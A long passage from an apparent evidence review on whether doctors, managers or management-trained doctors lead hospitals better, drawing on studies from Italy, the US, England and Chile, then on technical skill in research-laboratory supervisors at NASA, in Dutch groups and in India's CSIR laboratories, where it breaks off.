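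The results may also differ because the studies sampled different hospitals. The study of 546 institutions suggests that doctors are unusually common as leaders only at the very top of the rankings. If so, Goodall would find a strong link among the top 100, See and colleagues would find almost none among nearly 2,000 mostly ordinary hospitals, and both could be correct. The link at the top might still be a selection effect, because elite hospitals are often attached to medical schools, where academic doctors hold many of the senior posts.

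Hospital size could also push the results in different directions, though it is probably not the main explanation. Doctors tend to run larger hospitals. Hospitals get credit in the magazine's score for treating many patients and offering many services, but large hospitals tend to get worse safety grades. In See and colleagues' 2021 study, 38% of hospitals with fewer than 200 beds had an A in the spring, compared with 22% of those with 400 or more. However, adjusting for size did not reveal an advantage for doctors in the safety grades or reduce the advantage that Goodall found.

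Finally, doctors run so few American hospitals that even large studies are imprecise. See and colleagues estimated an adjusted odds ratio of 1.38 for patients' recommendations, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.98 to 1.93. About 34% of the hospitals run by managers had four or five stars, so that range implies between 33% and 49% for otherwise similar hospitals run by doctors. The study therefore can't rule out either a substantial benefit from a chief executive's medical training or no benefit at all.

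### Doctors with management training in Italy

In Italy, doctors run most of the larger public hospitals, and many of these doctors have trained in management. For decades the public health specialty has prepared Italian doctors to run hospitals, and since 1995 its national curriculum has emphasised subjects such as planning and personnel management. *Organizing professionals and their impact on performance* (Sarto, Veronesi and Kirkpatrick, 2018) covers 90 to 96 hospitals a year from 2008 to 2010. Doctors made up 59% of the chief executives, and about half of these doctors were public health specialists and therefore hybrid leaders.

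Sarto and colleagues first compared all the hospitals led by doctors with all those led by non-doctors. They combined the length of patients' stays before surgery and overall into one measure, and recorded whether each hospital was better or worse than the median. Hospitals led by doctors had about 4.9 times the odds of being better. On a second measure, which reflected how well hospitals avoided unnecessary or misdirected admissions, they had about 2.4 times the odds.

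The hospitals led by doctors did worse financially, with operating margins about a quarter of a standard deviation lower and spending per bed about 5% higher. Both results were statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%. The higher spending may not mean waste. If patients go home sooner, each bed serves more patients in a year, which raises the cost per bed even if the cost per patient stays the same.

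Hospitals whose chief executives had degrees in law or political science showed the opposite pattern, with higher margins but longer stays. This fits the common view that doctors favour care and administrators favour budgets.

There is limited evidence that hybrid leaders do well at both. The public health doctors' hospitals had shorter stays (odds ratio 2.9) but were no better at avoiding inappropriate admissions. Their finances were not significantly worse than other hospitals', but this is weak evidence that management training had removed the doctors' financial weakness. Their estimated spending per bed was still about 3% higher than other hospitals', compared with 5% higher for doctors as a whole. Each estimate had a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true figures for the two groups could easily be the same.

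Sarto and colleagues also compared the public health doctors with everyone else, including the other doctors. To isolate the value of management training, they would have had to compare doctors who had it with doctors who did not. They checked for reverse causality by relating results to the previous year's leaders and found similar patterns, but such a lag cannot rule out a selection effect.

### Doctors on boards and executive teams

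Doctors can influence a hospital without being its chief executive. *The involvement of medical doctors in hospital governance* describes a survey of 188 hospitals in seven European countries, in which about nine in ten leading doctors held formal management posts, mostly at department level, though these posts did not always give them the final say. A hospital with a professional manager at the top therefore usually has many doctors among its other leaders. Studies that compare chief executives are not comparing hospitals with and without medical leadership.

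Most research on doctors in these other roles concerns boards. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016) reviews it along with studies of chief executives. One of those studies, by Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), compared 102 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals. Trusts with a larger share of clinicians on the board had better official quality ratings. Whether the chief executive was a clinician made no significant difference.

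Bai and Krishnan found a similar pattern in 142 not-for-profit hospitals in California, where hospitals with no doctor on the board scored lower on quality of care. Jiang and colleagues studied 490 American hospitals and found that those with more doctors on the board's quality committee provided better care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and had lower death rates.

The financial results are less consistent. Goes and Zhan followed about 300 American hospitals over several years and found higher margins and occupancy rates where doctors were more involved in governance. Succi and Alexander, with the largest sample in the review (1,220 hospitals), found that doctors' involvement was associated with lower efficiency, measured by operating costs per admission.

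These findings support giving doctors some seats on a board, but not replacing a manager with a doctor as chief executive. A board with three doctors can still include an accountant and a lawyer, while only one person can be chief executive. Successful hospitals may also find it easier to recruit doctors to their boards.

Doctors also have influence through the executive teams that run hospitals day to day. Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, listed the executives at 847 American not-for-profit hospitals from 2010 to 2014. Only 14% of the doctors among them were chief executives. Glenn then used a change in how Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals. Rules announced in 2011 penalised hospitals if too many patients with heart failure, heart attacks or pneumonia were readmitted, and a related programme rewarded good or improving quality.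 Glenn compared 62 hospitals that always had a doctor on the executive team with hospitals that never did, giving more weight to those with similar earlier trends.

Readmissions fell by 0.27 percentage points more in the hospitals without doctors on the team, from an average rate of about 21%. With a standard error of 0.13, the difference was only just statistically significant. Death rates did not clearly differ. Glenn argues that doctors cared about quality before it affected payments, so the new incentives changed their behaviour less. Not-for-profit hospitals without doctors on the team responded much as for-profit hospitals did, which supports this explanation.

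The result is therefore more about how hospitals respond to money than about the overall quality of care. Hospitals without doctors in their leadership were also smaller, with an average of 101 beds, compared with 218 for those that always had one, and smaller hospitals may have responded differently for reasons unrelated to who led them. When Glenn looked only at chief executives, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with readmissions falling more under doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

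### Counting the studies

Reviewers have tried to settle the disagreement by counting results. Sarto and Veronesi found 19 quantitative studies, most of which favoured clinicians, and concluded that the evidence was "overwhelmingly" positive. But 84% of the studies compared different hospitals at one time, so selection effects could have biased many of them in the same direction. The studies were also not all independent, since three used similar samples of about 100 English trusts and Sarto or Veronesi had co-written four. One study that they counted as positive covered the ten top-ranked psychiatric hospitals in the United States, all of which were run by doctors, so it could not compare doctors with managers.

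Clay-Williams, Ludlow and colleagues (2017) were more cautious in *Medical leadership, a systematic narrative review*. They included 16 studies published since 2005 that compared medical with non-medical leaders. Twelve found differences in favour of doctors, but only eight linked these differences to hospital performance or patient outcomes. Clay-Williams and colleagues concluded that there was "a modest body of evidence" for including doctors on boards, and that few researchers had directly compared doctors with other managers.

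A later review, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024), found eight quantitative studies from 2000 to 2022. Four favoured doctors, one favoured non-doctors, two had mixed results and one found no difference. Mohmad and colleagues concluded that hospitals generally perform better under doctors. However, three of the four studies that favoured doctors were about boards. Of the five studies of chief executives, only Goodall's clearly favoured doctors, so studies of boards and of chief executives should be counted separately.

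Two of the review's eight studies, by Tasi and colleagues and by Kaiser and colleagues, had mixed results. Mkandawire (2017) compared 60 American hospitals and found no difference in income, patients' ratings or death rates between those led by doctors and those led by managers. Fares and colleagues (2018) found that doctors were more likely to run the lower-ranked hospitals in the Arab world, but the ranking measured the hospitals' web presence, including the size of their websites, and not their care. The review did not include a 2022 study by See and colleagues, which also found no significant difference. All eight studies in the review compared different hospitals rather than following a hospital from one chief executive to the next.

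## Hospitals that changed how they chose chief executives

Two groups of economists, one studying Chile and the other England, have tracked individual hospitals as their chief executives changed. The Chilean study also separates doctors with management training from those without it.

### The Chilean reform

In 2003, after a scandal over illegal payments to senior officials, Chile's Congress changed how the government filled top public posts. Until then, the head of the regional health service had freely chosen each public hospital's chief executive. Doctors held 99% of these posts in 2004, though no law required it. Muñoz and Otero attribute this to a strong social norm, which the heads of the health services probably shared because they were doctors too.

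Under the new system the civil service advertises each post nationally. A recruitment firm grades the applicants, a committee interviews the best and picks three, and the head of the health service chooses one. The new chief executives also earned about 25% more than their predecessors. Part of their pay depended on meeting targets, but the largest penalty was 7% of a year's salary, and almost nobody scored badly enough to incur it.

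Hospitals adopted the new system gradually, starting in late 2005, and 88 of the 182 public hospitals in the study had adopted it by 2019. The government gave priority to larger hospitals. Once a hospital had adopted the system, it had to choose every later chief executive that way.

### Comparing hospitals before and after

Because hospitals adopted the system at different times, Muñoz and Otero could use those that had not yet adopted it, or never did, as a control group. They tracked each adopting hospital's death rate from six quarters before adoption to twelve quarters after and compared it with the control group's.

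They left earlier adopters out of the control group because the reform might still have been improving those hospitals. Suppose the reform lowers deaths by 0.2 per 100 patients at a hospital that has just adopted it, and by 0.1 at a hospital that adopted it a year earlier, over the same months. Subtracting the second fall from the first would make the reform look half as effective as it was.

Deaths in hospital fell by about 8% over the three years after adoption, compared with what the control hospitals' results would predict. The adopting hospitals started with 25.8 deaths per 1,000 admissions, so this is a fall to about 23.7, or roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000. A hospital with 6,000 admissions a year would have about 13 fewer deaths a year. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, or about one to three deaths per 1,000.

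This is a large effect for a change in how hospitals fill one post. In their online appendix, Muñoz and Otero compare it with an American estimate that paying hospitals 10% more for emergency patients aged 65 and over lowers deaths by 6%. In Chile, deaths among emergency patients over 65 fell by 11%. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different patients and counted deaths over different periods.

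The adopting hospitals were larger than the others and started with slightly higher death rates. But in the year before adoption, death rates, patient numbers and patients' characteristics changed by similar amounts in both groups. Death rates had not risen just before adoption, so the improvement was probably not a return to normal after a temporary rise.

A new chief executive might also improve results briefly just by being new. Muñoz and Otero tested this by looking at changes of chief executive under the old system, and found that those changes had no effect on death rates.

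### Checks on the patients

A hospital can lower its death rate by admitting healthier patients, without improving its care. Chilean public hospitals have little ability to do this, because local clinics refer patients based on where they live and what is wrong with them, and hospitals may not turn them away. Muñoz and Otero still checked in several ways whether hospitals were admitting healthier patients.

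The study used more than 1.1 million hospital stays from before the reform to estimate how a patient's risk of death depended on age, sex, insurance and illnesses. It then used these estimates to predict the number of deaths at each hospital. The predicted death rate barely changed after the reform, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about 8%.

Hospitals could still have turned away sicker patients in ways the records do not capture. If so, some of those patients would have died at home or in nearby hospitals, but deaths there did not rise significantly. Healthier patients might also have chosen a hospital because it was improving, but the results were similar for poorer patients, who could not easily go elsewhere, and for patients who had followed the referral rules exactly.

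The number of patients who died anywhere within 28 days of admission fell from 38.7 to 36.6 per 1,000. Deaths in hospital fell by the same amount, about two per 1,000, so the hospitals had not lowered their death rate merely by discharging dying patients early.

Muñoz and Otero found no significant change in infections and other complications, length of stay, or emergency readmissions within a month. They conclude that the hospitals did not reduce deaths at the expense of other aspects of care. The evidence is weaker for readmissions, where the estimate is consistent with anything from a 12% fall to a 17% rise.

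Fewer doctors left their jobs after the reform, while turnover among nurses and other staff did not clearly change. The hospitals had not raised doctors' pay, which public-sector rules largely fix. After talking to doctors and managers, Muñoz and Otero suggest that the new chief executives kept doctors by offering other benefits, such as flexible schedules. Columbia Business School, where Otero works, presents the lower turnover as a reason for the better care. This is plausible because other researchers have linked high turnover to higher death rates, but Muñoz and Otero did not test whether deaths fell most in the hospitals that kept the most doctors. Their staff records begin in 2011 and so miss the earliest adopters.

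### Management training and the fall in deaths

By 2019 doctors held 53% of the chief executive posts at hospitals that had adopted the new system. The reform lowered the share of these hospitals run by doctors without management training by about 30 percentage points, from 69% in the quarter before adoption. But it raised the share run by hybrid leaders, here doctors with postgraduate management training, by about 15 points from 20%. The share run by people with a first degree in a management subject rose by more than 20 points from 5%.

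Muñoz and Otero then estimated the reform's effect separately for hospitals that appointed different kinds of chief executive. The table shows their estimates, converted to percentages, and the range in which each true figure plausibly lies.

| Chief executive appointed under the new system | Change in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All those with known education | −7% | −11% to −3% |
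| With management training | −9% | −13% to −4% |
| Doctors with management training | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| Non-doctors with management training | −8% | −14% to −2% |
| Without management training | −3% | −7% to +1% |

Muñoz and Otero found a clear fall in deaths only where the new chief executive had management training. They detected no effect under chief executives without it, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Among the trained chief executives, they found no significant difference between doctors and non-doctors (p = 0.79).

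The gap between trained and untrained chief executives is well supported, although the range for the untrained includes a fall of up to 7%, so the reform may have helped somewhat under them too. The finding that doctors and non-doctors performed similarly is much less certain. Judging from the p-value, the true difference between them could be as large as 7 or 8 percentage points in either direction, about the size of the reform's whole effect.

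Hospitals run by doctors with formal management training improved at least as much as those run by non-doctors. Columbia Business School therefore gives the wrong impression when it states that the improvement came largely from leaders "with formal training in management rather than medicine". The results count against appointing doctors only if they have no management training.

The study's definition of "management training" is also broad. It covers first degrees in business, economics, accounting, public administration and engineering, as well as master's degrees and short executive diplomas. A doctor who had successfully run a large department for ten years might not count as trained, even though an engineer who had never managed anything would.

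### What the Chilean study leaves open

The reform introduced competitive selection and higher pay at the same time. Higher pay could have improved results by making chief executives work harder or by attracting better candidates. Muñoz and Otero found no sign that it made them work harder. In 13 of the 88 hospitals, the old chief executive won the new competition and stayed on with the new pay, and death rates there did not fall. A 2016 change in the law raised pay by about 15% for newly appointed chief executives who were doctors, and this did not affect death rates either. Both tests are small, as the first covered only 13 hospitals and the second only 17 appointments.

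They could not test whether the higher pay attracted better candidates, because they had no records of who applied or might have applied under the old system. A government that introduced competitive selection without the pay rise might therefore get a smaller improvement.

It is also unclear whether management training made people better chief executives. Able and ambitious people may be more likely to study management, and might have done just as well without it. Muñoz and Otero say their findings do not show that training improves performance. The reform created a natural experiment in how hospitals chose their leaders, but did not assign trained leaders to some hospitals and untrained ones to others, so the hospitals that attracted trained candidates may have been easier to improve.

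Evidence from private companies is another reason for caution. Muñoz and Otero cite Acemoglu, He and le Maire, who found that managers with business degrees lowered employees' wages without improving company performance. Muñoz and Otero suggest that Chilean hospitals differed because chief executives could not cut public-sector wages, and that people who choose public service may care more about its goals. They did not test either suggestion.

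The reason may matter little to a hospital choosing a chief executive, though, because management training is still useful for selecting candidates even if it is only a sign of ability. The reason matters more to a government considering whether to send all its current chief executives on a course.

### Individual chief executives in England

To test whether some chief executives consistently get better results than others, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied 469 people who ran English NHS hospitals between 2000 and 2014. Only 7% were doctors, and another 17% were nurses or members of other health professions. Of all the chief executives, 26% had a postgraduate management qualification. These figures come from the 2019 version of the paper, but Janke and colleagues found little effect of top directors in the latest version too.

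Janke and colleagues applied Bertrand and Schoar's method to 95 chief executives who had each run at least two hospitals for at least two years. They examined staffing and equipment, patient flow, clinical results, staff satisfaction and finances. On the usual statistical test, all of these varied very clearly with the chief executive.

Janke and colleagues then checked whether this test was reliable. They assigned the 95 chief executives to hospitals at random on a computer and repeated the analysis 100 times. These random assignments could not reveal any real effect of leadership, yet the test produced "significant" effects every time. For clinical results, 28% of the real chief executives appeared to have an individual effect, compared with 32% of the randomly assigned ones. Good and bad periods at particular hospitals were evidently showing up in the test as effects of whoever was in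 charge at the time.

A more reliable test is whether chief executives who did better than expected at one hospital also did so at the next. A coefficient of 1 would mean that performance carried over completely. The estimates were close to zero for clinical results (−0.04), staff satisfaction (−0.07) and finances (−0.05). The estimate for measures such as waiting times and length of stay was 0.20, but that may have reflected changes that began before the chief executive arrived. Pay carried over more clearly (0.28), so hospital boards seem to have paid some chief executives more without getting consistently better results from them.

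The result of the random assignments also weakens one part of the Chilean study. Muñoz and Otero rated each chief executive's quality from death rates and found that the reform brought in people with better ratings. But only 78 of the 673 people they rated had moved between hospitals. For the rest, a good rating may reflect only a few good years at the hospital. Muñoz and Otero checked that death rates changed as the ratings predicted when chief executives arrived or left, but some agreement was likely because the ratings came from the same hospitals' death rates. Neither the 8% fall in deaths nor the comparison by training depends on these ratings.

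### How both results can hold

The two studies measure different things, so their results can both be correct. Suppose a hospital's death rate is 2.6% under any chief executive chosen by an old system and 2.4% under any chosen by a new one. Changing the system saves lives, but a researcher who followed executives from one hospital to another within either system would see no difference in death rates and conclude that individual leaders do not matter.

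Real leaders differ more than that. About a quarter of the English chief executives had a management qualification. If such training mattered as much as it seemed to in Chile, those executives should have done somewhat better wherever they went, but the English study could easily have missed an effect of that size. About 7.25% of heart-attack patients in England died within 30 days. Cutting that rate by 8% would lower it by about 0.6 percentage points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The same chief executive's results at two hospitals typically differed by about as much on the combined clinical measures, so an improvement as large as Chile's would have been hard to distinguish from these ordinary differences.

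The two countries also started from different positions. In Chile, custom had kept almost everyone except doctors out of the job, so open competition gave hospitals access to many capable people they had not considered before. English hospitals had been choosing from a wide field since the Griffiths reform of the 1980s. Muñoz and Otero add that local boards in England appointed chief executives without strict selection criteria, and that the English reforms focused on autonomy and financial incentives instead.

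They also point out that 26% of English chief executives had management training, about the same as the 28% in Chile before the reform. England may not make similar gains, however, because the chief executives without training had different backgrounds. Most of those in Chile were doctors, while many in England were career managers who had worked their way up through several NHS organisations. Experienced hospital managers may gain less from a management degree than experienced doctors do.

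Hospital size may also explain part of the difference. The English hospitals averaged about 75,000 admissions a year, roughly twelve times as many as the Chilean ones. A new chief executive who can get to know most of a hospital's doctors, for example, will probably find it easier to persuade them to stay. Janke and colleagues suggest that a large hospital may have too much inertia for one person to change it in a few years.

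The short tenure of English chief executives is a less convincing explanation, since the Chilean death rates fell within three years. Longer tenure in England was also associated only with better finances and more satisfied staff, not with better clinical results. Ten years in the post was associated with an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation in both finances and staff satisfaction, but this may be because boards are more likely to keep a chief executive when the finances are sound and the staff are content.

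Another explanation from Janke and colleagues is that English chief executives worked under intense political pressure. Ministers set targets for finances and waiting times, and chief executives who missed them could lose their jobs. Someone in that position might sensibly put more effort into avoiding bad news than into improving the hospital over the long term.

### Management below the chief executive

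If a chief executive's influence is limited, the quality of management lower down may matter more. Bloom and colleagues have studied this in hospitals, using interviews like those McCormack and colleagues used in university departments. Muñoz and Otero report that Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) found that English hospitals with better management practices tended to have lower staff turnover and better results. This fits the Chilean finding that fewer doctors left after the reform, although the English evidence is a correlation.

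In the same study, *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, Bloom and colleagues found that English public hospitals were better managed where they faced more competition. One more rival hospital nearby lowered deaths among emergency heart-attack patients by about 10%. Outside pressure can therefore change how hospitals are managed, even if no one deliberately changes the type of person in charge.

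*Healthy Business?* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to nine countries. Only about a quarter of hospital managers at all levels reported any management training. Hospitals performed better where a larger share of middle managers had degrees such as an MBA, though this too is a correlation.

Based on this research and their own, Janke and colleagues advise against moving "turnaround" chief executives between hospitals in the hope of quick improvements, and recommend developing middle managers' skills instead. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second, because their study did not measure middle managers' skills. The Chilean results also suggest that a government need not choose between improving leadership at the top and improving middle management, since better selection of chief executives may improve management lower down.

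### The case for hybrid leaders

The Chilean study is the best evidence that doctors who run hospitals should also have management training. Deaths fell by about 9% where the new chief executive was a doctor with such training, compared with 3% where the chief executive had none. Sarto and colleagues' earlier results for Italy were weaker evidence for this.

There is less evidence that hybrid leaders are better than professional managers. One argument for hybrids is that doctors will not take orders from someone who knows less medicine than they do. A Chilean doctor who ran a hospital told the civil service that an engineer should advise a doctor in charge, because medical staff could dismiss the views of an engineer in charge by saying, "You don't understand this, you can't comment". If this were a serious handicap, non-doctors should have done clearly worse than doctors with the same kind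 of training. Muñoz and Otero found no sign that they did, but their estimates do not rule out a moderate handicap.

Doctors' turnover fell while hospitals were appointing more non-doctors, which also counts against the idea that doctors refuse to work under managers. But Muñoz and Otero did not report turnover separately for hospitals run by doctors and by non-doctors, so it might have fallen mainly under the hybrids.

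Chief executives with medical training may have an advantage at English teaching hospitals, where they achieved better clinical quality, according to the summary on VoxEU. In the 2019 paper, chief executives with a clinical background had clinical results about 0.2 standard deviations better at teaching hospitals than their results elsewhere would predict. That would make sense, because these hospitals treat complicated cases and employ many senior specialists.

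But the finding is fragile. Only five of the 25 chief executives with a clinical background in this part of the study were doctors, and the other 20 were nurses or members of other health professions. Chief executives who had worked in the private sector also did about 0.2 standard deviations better in teaching hospitals, which medical knowledge cannot explain unless many of them also had clinical backgrounds. Janke and colleagues tested 80 combinations of leader, hospital and result, and seven were significant at the 5% level, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

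Neither study tests Goodall's proposition that a leader should be among the best at the core work. Muñoz and Otero recorded whether chief executives had medical degrees, not how good they had been as doctors or how long they had practised.

The Chilean reform may have created hybrid leaders as well as selecting them. Under the old system, doctors who wanted to run a hospital had little reason to study management, since they could get the job without it. Chilean universities began to offer postgraduate programmes in health management at about the time of the reform, and Otero told Columbia Business School that the reform had given doctors who wanted these posts a reason to enrol. The first to enrol were probably those most interested in managing. If their interest or ability explains the better results, requiring every doctor in charge of a hospital to take the same courses would achieve less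 than the reform did.

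## Technical skill in the supervisors of research laboratories

The head of a small research section discusses experiments with the scientists who run them, while the chief executive of a hospital may never hear about a particular operation. If a leader's knowledge of the core work helps anywhere, it should help in the research section. Researchers who study these supervisors usually look at technical skill, meaning how well the supervisor understands the work and can do it, rather than citations or degrees. They compare it with skill at handling people and at administration. Much of this evidence is opinion about the supervisor, sometimes the supervisor's own.

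### Section heads at NASA

Andrews and Farris (1967) compared the skills of section heads at a NASA research centre with how innovative the scientists in their groups were. Groups were more innovative under heads with more technical skill and less innovative under heads with more administrative skill. The heads' human-relations skill made little difference. In *The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science*, a talk for personnel managers, Farris (1968) admitted that the results had surprised him and Andrews.

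This does not show that good administrators stifle ideas. NASA may have put them in charge of tightly scheduled projects that left scientists little room to invent anything. Or the heads who cared most about research may have neglected their paperwork, so poor administration was only a sign of interest in the science.

The weak result for human-relations skill fits an experiment Farris described in the same talk. Groups solving a problem in a laboratory produced more innovative solutions when the leader seemed less sensitive to members' feelings, more critical and less trusting. Farris thought these leaders provoked arguments, and that when neither the leader's solution nor the members' could win, the group had to look for a new one. Such leaders might do more harm in a real research group, whose members have to work together for years.

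Farris (1971), in *Executive Decision Making in Organizations*, added that technical skill alone predicted innovation at least as well as combinations of skills did. For example, knowing that a technically skilled supervisor was also good with people improved the prediction very little. The paper also mentions a strong positive link between human-relations skill and innovation, which contradicts the earlier account. This is probably a slip, because Farris concludes that colleagues in a laboratory help one another mainly through technical activities.

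### Freedom under skilled and unskilled heads

Andrews and Farris also looked at how much freedom each head gave the group. Groups with more freedom were more innovative when the head had weak skills, but freedom had no link with innovation when the head's skills were strong. Farris advised managers who lack the skills not to meddle.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose that groups under skilled heads score 60 for innovation whether or not they have much freedom, while groups under unskilled heads score 40 when closely controlled and 55 when left alone. Freedom then adds 15 points under an unskilled head and nothing under a skilled one. Likewise, the head's skill adds 20 points where heads control the work closely, but only 5 where they leave scientists free.

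In this invented example, the free groups under unskilled heads almost catch up with the others. Farris did not say whether this happened at NASA. Unskilled heads may have done best by leaving scientists alone, but having a skilled head may still have been better.

The pattern also appeared among heads with weak human-relations skill and among those with weak administrative skill. This weakens the obvious explanation, that heads who do not understand the work make bad decisions about it, so the fewer they make, the better. It is hard to see why someone who is bad at budgets should be a poor judge of experiments, and at NASA the heads with less administrative skill had the more innovative groups. The explanation works better if the same people tended to be weak in all three areas, but Farris did not report whether they were.

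A group's performance may also affect how its leader supervises it, as Farris warned in the same talk. In an experiment by Farris and Lim, leaders who had been made to believe that their groups were highly productive supervised them more loosely than leaders who believed the opposite. In another experiment, Day and Hamblin told leaders to supervise either closely or loosely, and showed that this changed their groups' performance.

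Some heads at NASA may have given freedom to scientists who had already produced good ideas. *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist–Supervisor Relationship* supports this possibility by listing recognised research competence among the things that help a scientist and a supervisor preserve their autonomy. Reverse causality might even explain why freedom was linked to good ideas only under unskilled heads. A head who cannot judge a proposed experiment may have to rely on the scientist's past record when deciding how much freedom to allow, whereas a more skilled head can judge the experiment itself.

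The value of freedom probably also depends on the scientists. In a Dutch doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Academic Leadership in Research Groups*, Verbree (2011) reviews research in which supervision improved the performance of junior researchers and newcomers more than autonomy did. Scientists needed less supervision as they gained experience. An unskilled head who leaves a group of new graduates alone may therefore get poor results, because nobody in the group can make up for what the head does not know.

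Experienced scientists can often get technical help from one another. Farris proposed in 1971 that any colleague, not only the supervisor, could help a scientist by clarifying a problem, finding relevant technical information or making sure that an idea got a fair hearing. Farris expected supervisors to do more than other colleagues to obtain resources and pass on news about the organisation. If Farris was right, a supervisor with little technical skill does less damage in a group of several good scientists who talk to each other.

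### Does technical skill matter less at the top?

Farris interpreted the NASA results using a theory by Floyd Mann, who argued in 1965 that leaders need a different mix of skills at each level of an organisation. The table shows how important Mann thought each skill was.

| Level | Technical skill | Human-relations skill | Administrative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, such as NASA section heads | Most important | Moderate | Little |
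| Middle | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Upper | Least important | Moderate | Most important |

Textbooks still teach a similar scheme. OpenStax's *The Nature of Management* says that in "most (but not all) situations" executives need less technical skill than first-line managers. In place of Mann's administrative skill, it lists conceptual skill, the ability to see the organisation as a whole.

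Mann's theory is consistent with what Griffiths and colleagues believed about the NHS, and with the finding that Chilean hospitals improved most clearly under chief executives with management training. It fits the evidence from universities less well. Vice-chancellors are about as far removed from laboratory work as a leader can be, yet Goodall found that British universities gained more top-rated departments under more highly cited vice-chancellors.

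The conflict is smaller than it looks, because even the least important skill can be useful. Vice-chancellors' citations explained less than half of the variation in universities' gains, so administrative skill may have mattered more. Goodall's leaders were also all experienced administrators, so they may have differed less in administrative skill than in scholarship. If so, scholarship would predict results even in a job that was mostly administration.

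Citations are also not the same as technical skill. If a chemist's fame helps a university's history department, it must do so in a way Mann's theory does not cover, perhaps by attracting good applicants.

Tonidandel, Braddy and Fleenor (2012) tested Mann's kind of claim directly in *Relative importance of managerial skills for predicting effectiveness*, and their results supported part of it. They studied 733 managers on a leadership development programme. The managers' peers rated their skills, and their bosses rated their effectiveness. Administrative skill was the best predictor of effectiveness, and it became more important at higher levels of management. Human skills also mattered more than technical skill, though technical skill still made a significant difference.

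The managers in Tonidandel and colleagues' study were not laboratory heads, and they were rated by their bosses rather than by the results of the people they managed. A section head who keeps to budgets and deadlines may please the boss even if the section produces no innovations. That could be why administrative skill looks so valuable in this study and so unhelpful in Andrews and Farris's NASA study, which measured the scientists' innovation.

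### Later studies of laboratory supervisors

More than thirty years after the NASA study, Farris returned to the subject with a much larger sample of 2,172 technical professionals, and the results were more favourable to people skills (Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, 2004, *Supervisors in R & D laboratories*). Professionals whose supervisors had more technical skill worked in more stimulating environments, but the supervisors' people skills and administrative skills were more strongly linked to a stimulating environment. Professionals in more stimulating environments also performed better and were more satisfied with their jobs.

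Professionals whose supervisors had strong administrative skills tended to work in more stimulating environments, and professionals in more stimulating environments tended to perform better. But when environments were equally stimulating, professionals with administratively skilled supervisors tended to perform worse, especially if the environments were dull.

A hypothetical calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that one extra point of administrative skill in a supervisor makes the environment 0.4 points more stimulating, and that each of those points raises a professional's performance by 0.5 points. The indirect gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. If the same extra skill directly lowers performance by 0.1 points, perhaps through more forms and meetings, performance still rises by 0.1 points overall. With a direct loss of 0.3 points, it falls by 0.1 points. Whether a laboratory should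 want good administrators as supervisors depends on which effect is larger.

Supervisors' technical and people skills helped performance directly, but they helped less where the environment was already stimulating. This resembles the NASA finding that the head's skill seemed to matter less when scientists had plenty of freedom. In both cases, good working conditions may have partly substituted for a skilled supervisor. Cordero and colleagues' results are correlations, though, and performing well may also lead professionals to find their work more stimulating and think better of their supervisors.

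University research groups are a different setting because their leaders usually still do research. Verbree combined surveys from 2002 and 2007 of 325 leaders of biomedical and health research groups in the Netherlands. The groups averaged about 12 scientific staff. The leaders rated how strongly they agreed that their staff saw them as highly skilled scientists, and said whether they felt more like researchers than managers.

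Leaders who believed that their staff thought highly of them had published more, even after Verbree adjusted for group size and several other factors. Leaders who felt more like researchers than managers had been cited more often. Leaders who spent more time on outside activities, such as conferences, lectures and editorial boards, had more publications and citations.

These results are weak evidence that a leader's skill improves the group's work. Verbree measured output by searching for papers under the leader's name, so the count left out anything that group members published without the leader. The papers also dated from the three years before each survey, so leaders who had recently published a lot could reasonably believe that their staff were impressed, whether or not any of the staff had benefited.

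The link between skill and output also depended on how output was measured. When Verbree divided publications by group size, the leader's reputation with the staff no longer made a significant difference. Outside activities were the only leadership or management factor that did, and they may partly result from success, since conferences invite well-known scientists to speak.

The benefit of an accomplished leader may depend on how long a project has existed. *Status and Performance in Small Professional Organizations*, an analysis of scientific research projects, found that older leaders with higher status and higher degrees suited the early stages best, while success in longer-established projects was more closely associated with leaders of lower status. A new project may need a leader with enough standing to attract money and staff. But age, rank and degrees are poor measures of technical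 skill, so a less senior leader of an established project may have understood the work just as well.

### New directors in India's public laboratories

All these studies compare groups whose leaders were appointed in the usual way. A natural experiment in India offers better evidence about cause and effect, although it concerns directors of whole laboratories rather than supervisors of small groups.

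India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research ran 42 public laboratories with more than 12,500 scientific and technical staff. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) studies what happened after Raghunath Mashelkar took charge of the council in the mid-1990s. Mashelkar had previously run the council's chemistry laboratory in Pune, which by 1994 held 88% of the foreign patents granted to all 42 laboratories. He wanted the other laboratories to follow Pune's example by patenting their inventions abroad and licensing them to multinational companies.

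The government set scientists' salaries, so Mashelkar could not reward inventors with a pay rise. Instead, the council gave staff 40% of the income from licences and industrial projects. In later data, the average inventor of a licensed patent received about $2,200, or roughly 40% of a senior scientist's annual salary.

In many laboratories the money made little difference at first because the existing directors opposed the policy, fearing that their institutions would become "labs on rent" for foreign companies. Directors controlled spending on equipment, and some refused to fund the work scientists needed to do to obtain patents.

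Mashelkar could not dismiss the old directors. A director left only at the end of a six-year contract or at age 60, whichever came first. Mashelkar could therefore choose new directors who agreed with him, but he could not control when posts became vacant. All the old directors had left by 2000. Choudhury and colleagues compared each laboratory before and after its first change of director, used the other laboratories in the same years as a comparison, and adjusted for government and industry funding.

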